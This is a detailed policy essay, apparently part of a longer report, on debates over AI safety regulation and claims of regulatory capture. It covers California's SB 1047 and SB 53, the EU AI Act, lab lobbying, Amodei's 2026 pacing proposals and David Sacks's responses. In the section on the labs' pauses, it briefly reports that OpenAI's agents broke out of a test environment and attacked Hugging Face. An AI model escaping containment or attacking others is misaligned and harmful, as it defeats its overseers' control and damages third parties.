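The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Wiener then amended it to meet concerns from industry groups, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. By 5 June a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, measured by the market price of cloud computing. Later that month the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a substantial rewrite, and it gave its reasons in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June.

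| | Draft of 16 April | Committee's proposal, 18 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Same as June |
| When a fine-tuned copy counts as a new covered model | Never | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million |
| Exemption by self-certification | Yes | No | No |
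| Outside audit | Where appropriate | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |
| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | All those in a person's custody or control | Modified copies only if the developer controls them | Only those the developer controls |

The bill would have covered a model only if it exceeded both the computing threshold and the cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, a start-up would not have been covered just because it could afford 10²⁶ operations. From 2027 the state could have changed the number of operations by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation. These provisions partly answer Friedberg's complaint that fixed numbers become outdated.

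The committee dropped the self-certified exemption partly because of an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. A developer had to decide whether its model was safe enough for the exemption before training it, when there was no model to test. The Chamber called this a catch-22, and the committee also found it confusing.

In its analysis, the committee proposed that from 2028 developers would need a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before releasing a covered model. This was the closest the bill came to licensing, though the committee insisted in the same document that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime". One host had complained in May of a government checkmark, and the June proposal made his complaint more accurate. The final text did not include the requirement.

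In August the legislature softened the bill further. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), written by supporters of the bill, explained that the 19 August version no longer contained criminal violations. Developers would face civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though a court could still order a developer to fix an unreasonable risk before anyone was hurt.

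Legislators made other concessions between the June proposal and the final text that summer. They dropped the planned Frontier Model Division but kept a board to approve changes to the thresholds, and barred its members from having a financial interest in any company it regulated. They also removed a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, which would have required developers to vouch for the result. Developers would instead have had to take "reasonable care", the standard in negligence law, which depends on whether they behaved sensibly.

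The legislature may have hurt small companies by deleting one rule from the bill. Earlier drafts required developers that sold access to covered models, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices and not to discriminate unlawfully between customers. That rule would have restrained the largest suppliers in their dealings with start-ups.

### The final duties

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. The Dynamist's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024) gives the Senate vote as 30 to 9. More senators opposed the bill than in May, even though it had become weaker in most respects.

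The California Legislature's final text required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model and publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and keep enough information for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count as critical harm.

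Under SB 1047, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026. The developer would also have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after a model's first release, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Because the statement was due after the release, no official would have had to approve anything first. To stop a dangerous release, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge.

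The bill would also have protected employees and contractors who warned the attorney general or the state's labour commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protection applied even if their employer had broken no law, and even if the model was too small to be a covered model. Developers would have had to let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response. None of the hosts' recorded objections concerned these provisions, which would have cost little and made it easier to catch a lab that exaggerated its safety work.

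### The December episode

Trump had already chosen Sacks as his AI and crypto czar when the All-In Podcast recorded *DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google's AI comeback*, and Sacks missed the recording because he was in Washington. Friedberg asked the guest, Aaron Levie, who heads the software company Box, what he had thought of earlier attempts to regulate AI, and recalled that California's bill had specified "the number of parameters in a model".

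No version of SB 1047 discussed above used a parameter count to decide which models to cover. Friedberg had made the same mistake a year earlier in attributing a parameter limit to Biden's order. A parameter limit would treat a large model trained briefly as more dangerous than a smaller one trained at enormous expense, while SB 1047's coverage depended on the computing power and money used for training. Friedberg's broader objection, that a law shouldn't single out models by their size, applies to both measures.

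Levie said he had opposed the bill, for two main reasons. The first was that companies would be "in for a world of hurt" if every state took a different approach. Altman had raised much the same concern in May. This is a reasonable objection to any state law on AI, even a well-written one. But Congress had passed no equivalent law, and it could still have passed one that overrode, or pre-empted, SB 1047.

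He also complained that the bill treated AI progress as inherently risky and increased the consequences for developers. He feared that a company would need "a whole council" before each release, because the government might sue it for hundreds of millions of dollars "if one person does something wrong with the model". He was right that the bill would have required deliberation before a release. But one person's misuse would not have made the developer liable for a penalty unless the developer had also broken the law, for example by failing to take reasonable care.

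The bill capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. A first penalty of $200 million would have required a model trained with at least $2 billion of computing power. Victims could also have sought damages, which might have been much larger in a catastrophe. Levie also worried about small updates, but a developer that had filed a statement for a model would not have needed to file another for each modified version.

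Neither man accused the bill's supporters of protecting incumbents. Levie valued the competition between "5 or 6 players" and wanted them all to move as fast as possible. Most of the companies he was defending were incumbents, so his argument that the bill would slow them down is hard to reconcile with the claim that such rules are written to benefit them.

### What Sacks said

Statements from 2024 in which Sacks mentions SB 1047 are hard to find. This is surprising, because the bill was that year's most prominent example of the kind of regulation he had warned about. Other venture capitalists were vocal about the bill, and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz opposed it especially forcefully, as Brice (2024) recalled that December in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*.

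Sacks talked for hours every week and posted often, so he may well have criticized the bill. One of the short unlabelled remarks in the Altman interview could also be his. But Friedberg's and Levie's arguments shouldn't be attributed to him. His documented attacks on California's AI laws come later. According to MeriTalk, he complained on All-In about a "regulatory frenzy" in the states after California had passed SB 53, which requires large developers to report on their safety measures. By then he was speaking as a White House official.

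### Open-weight models

Levie asked whether Mark Zuckerberg would want to release the next version of Llama if Meta faced so much liability. The amendments reduced this problem but did not remove it.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Meta can't do any of this once people have downloaded Llama. In the May interview one of the hosts had praised Meta for leaving Llama unrestricted and putting the safeguards in a separate program, Llama Guard. This works for customers who want the safeguards, but anyone else can leave the program out.

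SB 1047 required developers of both open-weight and closed models to take reasonable care against the same harms, and to consider what might happen if someone removed a model's safeguards or trained it further. Developers of open-weight models would have found this much harder. Meta could not have used Llama's licence to pass the liability on to its users, because the bill voided such contract terms.

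The Assembly committee had doubts of its own about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on additional data. Under its June proposal, the original developer remained responsible for a copy until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model a covered one in the first place. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It cited leaked and perhaps unreliable figures according to which OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. By OpenAI's own account, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens:

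(13 × 10¹²) ÷ (2 × 10⁵) = 65 million

A stranger could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of the original training data, while the original developer remained responsible for the copy. The final text may have narrowed this responsibility by accident. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting error because cheaper copies are far more common. The developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications.

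If Meta's lawyers had decided that the next Llama was too risky to publish, some start-ups might have turned to closed models, and the bill would have helped OpenAI and Anthropic without applying to any start-up. This is the hosts' best remaining argument about incumbents, although neither Friedberg nor Levie made the full argument in December.

The bill's defenders pointed out that no open-weight model available when it passed, not even Llama 3.1, was large enough to be covered. In the final version, the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to build a remote switch into a model it gave away. A start-up that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would also not have taken on the duties of a covered model's developer. Sacks later feared that the 2026 federal bill would impose such duties on start-ups that fine-tuned models.

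Developers also faced some liability without SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, argued that software companies wrongly assume they can't be sued. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice influenced by effective altruism, that no principle of common law lets a company "off the hook" because a computer caused the harm. If he is right, releasing a model carelessly was already a legal risk, and the bill mainly spelled out what care should involve.

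The most important reply is that open models may be more dangerous, because nobody can recall them once they are published. If a future model could help a small group kill thousands of people, that would be a good reason to hesitate before publishing it, and rules that are harder on open models would reflect a difference in risk, not favouritism towards closed labs. If such models are a long way off, or add little to what a determined person can already learn, the same rules would discourage useful releases for almost no gain in safety. In 2024 nobody could say with confidence how a court would interpret "reasonable care" for an open-weight model, and a cautious company might have stopped publishing its models before any court ruled on the question.

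### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) says he was concerned about which models the bill covered. In his veto message he wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

This is close to what Friedberg argued in November 2023, when he wanted governments to regulate applications instead of methods, and it has the same weakness. A model used mostly to answer simple customer questions might also be able to help someone make a biological weapon, so a rule based on its usual use would miss the danger that SB 1047 was meant to address.

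Newsom disagreed with the hosts and their guests on other points. He worried that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models would give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, while Sacks had dismissed action before any harm as punishment for a "pre-crime". And he thought a California law might be justified if Congress did nothing, though neither Altman nor Levie wanted one.

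He did not accuse the bill's supporters of trying to protect the large labs. A law that addressed his objection about smaller models would have had to cover more companies, including some of the start-ups that the $100 million threshold was meant to exempt.

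## Did the leading AI companies behave as the argument predicts?

If safety rules protect the leading AI companies, those companies should lobby for them, and start-ups and their investors should lobby against them. Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento took up such rules three times between 2023 and 2025, and contrary to this prediction, most of the leading companies tried to weaken or stop them. In 2026, however, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for binding rules and slower development, which gave Sacks better evidence than he had before.

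### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. While drafting it, officials considered treating general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, because customers could use them for almost anything. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people might put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that month gave developers of general-purpose models a separate, shorter list of duties.

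Altman complained about the EU's AI Act in London on 24 May 2023, eight days after he had asked US senators for a licensing agency. He said OpenAI would try to comply but would leave Europe if it couldn't, and two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The Act was already well advanced, whereas nobody had yet written the licensing law he wanted. Sacks could reply that a licence keeps rivals out, while the Act mostly made work for OpenAI. That may be right, but then the claim is only that labs like the rules that help them, and anyone making it has to show which rules those are.

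Smaller companies lobbied over the Act as well, and what may have been an attempt at capture came from a newcomer, Mistral, the French start-up whose open models one of the All-In hosts had praised. According to *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, helped found Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it.

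### The letters about SB 1047

The large labs had some reason to support SB 1047. They could afford the paperwork it required, and the bill might have discouraged Meta from publishing open-weight models that competed with theirs.

OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill in a letter to Senator Wiener on 21 August, a week before the final votes. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that he supported developing frontier models safely. But he thought only the federal government should regulate them, because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and he warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly true, since Kwon objected mainly to state regulation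 itself. Two former OpenAI researchers also criticised the letter, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill.

Google and Meta sent Wiener their own objections that summer. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in many start-ups, wrote to him on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry. The day after OpenAI's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged the governor to veto the bill as premature. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* describes fierce opposition from major technology companies, start-ups and venture capitalists, groups that the capture thesis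 predicts would take opposite sides.

Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill. In July it offered its support if legislators dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and the power to penalize developers before any harm occurred. The legislature largely agreed to both. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. He later recalled having "mixed feelings" about it. A company that wanted a regulator to keep rivals out is unlikely to have asked the state to drop the new agency.

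Musk supported the bill on 26 August, posting on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. His company xAI was then challenging OpenAI and had enough money to train a covered model, so he doesn't fit well as either an incumbent or a struggling newcomer.

### Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, a few days before the legislature passed it. No other major AI company supported it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it".

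In this case Anthropic, a leading lab, did ask for a safety law, and Sacks attacked the company for it the following month. But the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is hard to see which start-up it keeps out. Any advantage for Anthropic would have been over companies of its own size. It had maintained a public safety framework since 2023 and could comply with little extra work, while a large rival with looser safety practices had more to do.

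Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's endorsement of the state bill by saying that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He said he would have preferred a single federal standard, but that Anthropic backed the bill because Congress had made no progress on one.

| Company or person | Measure | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
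| OpenAI | EU AI Act | General-purpose models are not high-risk in themselves | September 2022, made public in June 2023 |
| Google and Meta | SB 1047 | Objected | Summer 2024 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 | Opposed | 2 August 2024 |
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed, preferring federal rules | 21 August 2024 |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | July and 21 August 2024 |
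| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | SB 1047 | In favour, with hesitation | 26 August 2024 |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed | 8 September 2025 |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Could "live with it" | After the bill passed in September 2025 |

### What policy experts feared

Kevin Wei, a fellow at the research organisation RAND, and three co-authors at Harvard studied what regulatory capture in American AI policy might look like. In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts, who were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. He did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. His co-authors helped him sort the answers into categories.

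Most of the experts worried that industry would get rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and duties that fall on the businesses using a model instead of its developer. One said companies had tried to raise the compute threshold in the EU AI Act so that it would cover fewer models. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other sceptic, who worked at a think tank, said AI companies had not yet sold their products well enough to have a market worth protecting.

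The second reason no longer applies, because Anthropic now earns tens of billions of dollars a year. The economist's reason holds up better, because training costs have also risen.

The experts also described how companies exert influence, mentioning agenda-setting, or steering what lawmakers talk about, in 15 of the 17 interviews and ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. A company can set the agenda by publishing a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers then use as their starting point. A former congressional staff member suggested that a large company could benefit by turning what it already does into law, which saves it from doing more and forces its competitors to match it. Anthropic's position on SB 53 fits that description fairly well.

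Wei and colleagues cite the All-In Podcast as one of many places where people discussed capture in 2023. They also question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, including Andreessen Horowitz. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured.

Seventeen interviews can show what informed people feared, but not how often companies lobbied in each direction. The experts also spoke before the fight over SB 1047. Sacks would add that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million in 2023, so the study comes from inside the network he describes. But the public letters about SB 1047 support the same conclusion as the interviews.

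### Why a company might fight a law it says it wants

A defender of the capture thesis can still explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. A state law is a nuisance to a national company, and a single federal regulator controlling entry to the market would protect it far better. OpenAI might therefore have fought the bill in the hope of getting such a regulator.

Kwon's letter suggests what federal rules OpenAI wanted. He listed three bills in Congress that the company supported. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers, a basis in law. The other two would have paid for research computing and for education. None would have created a licence. He also praised Biden's executive order, saying it "reinforced our existing practices". In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. At least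 in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI seems to have wanted the federal government to stop states from regulating AI and to require little of AI companies itself. That would also have benefited OpenAI, but it would not have shut out competitors.

Another defence is that the companies differ, and by 2025 Sacks was mostly criticising Anthropic. The thesis is then easier to defend, but it only claims that one lab wants regulation for its own protection, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta passed up the same protection. The obvious alternative is that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, came to that view after many years of listening to corporate spin, though he offers it as a personal judgement. He also quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that the staff are sincere but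 thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve.

A company can also favour regulation in general and object to most of the actual clauses. Wei and colleagues note that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. Amodei gives a more respectable reason in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says that when Anthropic set itself a fixed list of safety requirements, it could spend 95% of the effort on the least important ones and still miss some of the biggest risks. A law is harder to revise than a company's own list. Both motives lead companies to ask for softer bills. The hosts warned that the labs would make the rules stricter, but there is little sign that the labs tried to do so before 2026.

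### The "DMV for AI"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more in the June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that transparency rules had been the right approach while the risks were uncertain, but were no longer enough. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much harm AI could do to computer security. He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified outsider would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable.

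This is close to the licence Altman described in 2023, and the company now asking for it was among the richest in the industry. Stigler's theory predicts this kind of request, and the hosts had been warning about it for three years.

By August the discussion had moved to a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under the oversight of a government commission. Sacks said on All-In that both Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of the 21 August episode, also lists Altman and Musk as supporters. Freedom Bunker quotes Sacks calling the "self-regulatory" label a "total fig leaf", because the body would report to the government and would test and approve models before release. He expected queues at this "DMV for AI" to let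 China pull ahead, and said the body would "become pure regulatory capture".

He made two stronger points in the episode than the joke about the queue. He argued that FINRA protects the big banks from start-ups, and an industry that helps to run its own regulator has an obvious chance to protect its largest firms in the same way. He also predicted that regulators would end up banning open models in the name of fairness, by holding everyone to a safety standard that open models, by design, cannot meet. If the standard includes monitoring users and withdrawing faulty models, only closed labs will pass, whatever the intention was. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules which "leave room for open-weights models", but he did not explain how a test would do so.

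The queue depends on how the testing works. Amodei's June proposal allows for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, and for several private testers that the government authorizes and inspects. Competing testers would probably work faster, but they would also have a reason to be lenient, since a developer could switch to another tester. Lenient tests would do little to protect the public.

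According to Shortform, Friedberg thought that once AI systems could improve themselves without human help, a lab would need only chips, power and a network connection, and could move to a country with few rules. If labs can leave that easily, an American regulator will protect neither the public nor the incumbents, whose competitors would work from abroad. On the race with China, Kahn replied to Sacks that China's rules on labelling AI content are already stricter than America's.

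### "Go ahead"

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down how fast they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. He wanted every lab to give evaluators the same access as employees, industry and democratic governments to cooperate on the pace of development, and talks with China. Altman replied that he agreed and would let in evaluators too, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

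By then Sacks had left his post as AI czar and chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. On 13 September he answered on X, "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead" (reprinted in Townhall, 2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and that, by their own account, their lead was growing. If their unreleased models frightened them, he said, they could slow down without anyone's permission, and he would support them. He said they did not need an approval process, a suspension of antitrust law, or evaluators to police competitors who were well behind. He also thought they had selfish reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose a lab to enormous lawsuits.

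The usual answer is that a lab which slows down alone loses its place and makes the world little safer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile article, quotes Amodei's version of it. He wrote that regulation is the most effective method because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a lab would value the extra safety at *B* if all the frontier labs slowed down. If it slows down alone, it gets only a share *s* of that benefit, because its competitors' models stay as dangerous as before, and it loses *L* in customers and staff. It will slow down alone only if

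s × B > L

With invented figures of $10 billion for *B*, a quarter for *s* and $4 billion for *L*, the lab would gain $2.5 billion in safety by slowing down alone but lose $4 billion, so it keeps going. Under a rule that binds everyone, it gets the whole $10 billion and keeps its customers. That gives it good reason to ask for the rule even if it has no interest in keeping start-ups out. A lab that does want to keep them out would ask for the same rule, so an observer can't tell from the request which kind of lab is making it.

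Sacks's reply is in effect that *L* is small, because a company with a long lead can slow down for a while before anyone overtakes it. But the length of that lead is disputed. In his next essay, at the end of November, Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The market also doesn't look like a duopoly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding ability.

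The post is also hard to follow on antitrust law. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed an exemption to form a cartel, then said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust authorities look for exactly this kind of agreement, in which the two leading sellers hold back their products. Each company can legally slow down by itself, but a joint slowdown would probably require a government's involvement.

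The American Conservative takes up the cartel charge and says that pacing would be a boon to incumbents. That depends on who has to slow down. A limit on only the most advanced models holds back the leaders and lets others catch up, while a limit on everybody preserves the ranking and lets the leaders spend less on defending it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he doesn't think the company in front should choose the speed. Karpf and Sacks distrust Amodei for similar reasons but want opposite things, since Karpf's remedy is for someone other than the industry to regulate it.

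### The pauses

OpenAI had slowed down a month before Sacks dared it to. In July its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August OpenAI said it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added new controls.

Anthropic followed in the autumn. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's behaviour and protect its parameters from theft, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.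 It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that would make the next one more capable. It may use the model for safety research during that time. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement.

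Both pauses support Sacks's main point that the labs did not need permission. They also count against his suspicion that the companies wanted regulatory capture. He had written that if they did not slow down, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". They did slow down somewhat, and by Amodei's account no security incident forced Anthropic to do so. But Sacks said in the same post that slowing down was simply good business. On that reading, almost nothing the labs did could have counted in their favour, because continuing would be taken as a bid for capture and stopping as looking after their customers.

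A fairer question is how far the pauses set the companies back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and it is half the lead if the gap between labs is about three months. Yet Anthropic continued smaller research projects, and *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news story, reports that the company had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. Anthropic had also just listed its shares on the Nasdaq, and they rose 5% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

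Google kept releasing models that autumn while Anthropic was holding back, which is evidence for the other side because the argument for a common rule predicts it. Meta had not promised to slow down either. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, did write in a September post that alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, could become the "gating factor" as Meta got closer to the frontier. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* included Wang's post alongside Sacks's.

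### The November proposals

On the day it disclosed the delay, Anthropic also made its clearest request for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for companies at or near the frontier. They would assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. They would submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators the same access as an employee. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The authorities could stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

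Parts of the proposal would write Anthropic's existing practices into law. Six METR researchers had been working inside the company since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But the proposed waiting period is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic had just adopted, and it would most burden whichever company was ahead.

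Other details of Amodei's proposal are hard to reconcile with capture. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in many areas, whereas OpenAI in 2024 wanted federal rules to replace state ones. Amodei would also keep existing civil liability, so a company that followed every rule could still lose a lawsuit if it had been careless. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. Sacks had accused the labs in September of seeking an approval process that would supersede product liability, but Amodei's proposal would leave that liability in place.

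The risk to competition concerns companies that are nearing the frontier. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. A law that required spending on that scale would be a real obstacle even to a well-funded challenger. The arrangement also means that Anthropic pays the people who check its work. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, complained that incumbents would get to write rules made for labs with armies of lawyers and "close the club" behind them, in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. He added that Amodei had written pages about keeping AI under control and nothing about controlling the officials who would hold the off switch. But in June Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he didn't say what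 they would be.

Other critics found the plan too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that the Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want a law on AI. A company that expects a law has good reason to propose one it can accept before someone else proposes a ban. This would explain the timing of the essay whether or not Anthropic also hopes to hold back its competitors.

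## Did the argument help Sacks become White House AI czar?

On 5 December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, named Sacks "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar". Sacks had spent the previous year and a half accusing AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. That may have helped him get the job, but so may the millions of dollars he had raised for Trump, his speech at the Republican convention and his old friendships with people close to the new president.

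### Before the fundraiser

Sacks donated to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, and he condemned Trump after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Atlantic's *The Venture-Capital Populist* (2026), a hostile profile by George Packer, quotes him saying on All-In a few days later that Trump had come to "an ignominious end in American politics". By then Facebook and Twitter had banned Trump, and Sacks soon turned his anger on the "Big Tech oligarchs" he thought were threatening free speech. Packer calls free speech Sacks's entry point into Trump's movement. Sacks took that step nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his views on AI regulation can't explain it.

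The argument fit what Sacks was already saying. In 2022 he told another podcast that the next successful Republican should say, "We do not represent the interests of these oligarchs." The following year he extended this criticism to OpenAI, accusing it of regulatory capture.

Sacks still did not support Trump. In NPR's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026), Packer recalled that Sacks first backed Florida governor Ron DeSantis for the 2024 nomination.

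By then Trump had taken his own position on AI. Defense One (2024) reported that he promised at a rally in late 2023 to repeal Biden's executive order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. Sacks had attacked the order on All-In in early November, and someone on Trump's staff may have heard him. But a Republican candidate hardly needed Sacks to persuade him to oppose a Democratic president's order, and Trump made the promise at least five months before Sacks endorsed him.

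### The summer of 2024

On 6 June Sacks and Palihapitiya held a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's house in San Francisco, and about 100 people came. Tickets cost $50,000, or $300,000 with extras such as a photograph with Trump. According to The Western Journal's *San Francisco Tech Mogul Goes All-In for Trump*, Sacks said on Fox Business that the evening had raised $12 million, against a target of $5 million. The Western Journal is partisan, but Fox News also put the total at roughly $12 million and reported that Sacks had formally endorsed Trump. Packer writes that much of the money came from people in the cryptocurrency business.

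Sacks wanted the event to do more than raise money. A week earlier, he had said on All-In that other technology leaders privately supported Trump, and that the event might start a "preference cascade", in which people admit to an opinion once they see others do so. *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump* (Mathews, 2024) lists Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among those who declared for Trump in the following weeks. The order of events fits Sacks's prediction, but it doesn't show that he changed anyone's mind.

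Trump appeared on All-In two weeks after the fundraiser. "I love David's house," he told the hosts, adding that it had "made the biggest impression". The chapter list for All-In's *In conversation with President Trump* (2024) covers taxes, the federal debt, Ukraine, Israel, abortion, China, COVID-19, immigration and the Kennedy assassination files, but not AI. According to Summify's *In conversation with President Trump*, a machine-made summary, AI came up in connection with the electricity it needs. Both documents could have left out a passing remark about regulation, but the hosts did not make regulation a topic in their roughly fifty minutes with Trump.

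The Republican Party platform, published on 8 July, promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", which it said "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development rooted in "Free Speech and Human Flourishing". GZERO Media noted that the platform did not explain how the order was harmful. Sacks would have agreed that the order hindered innovation, but a rule can hinder every company equally, and the passage on AI does not mention start-ups or the large companies that might want to shut them out.

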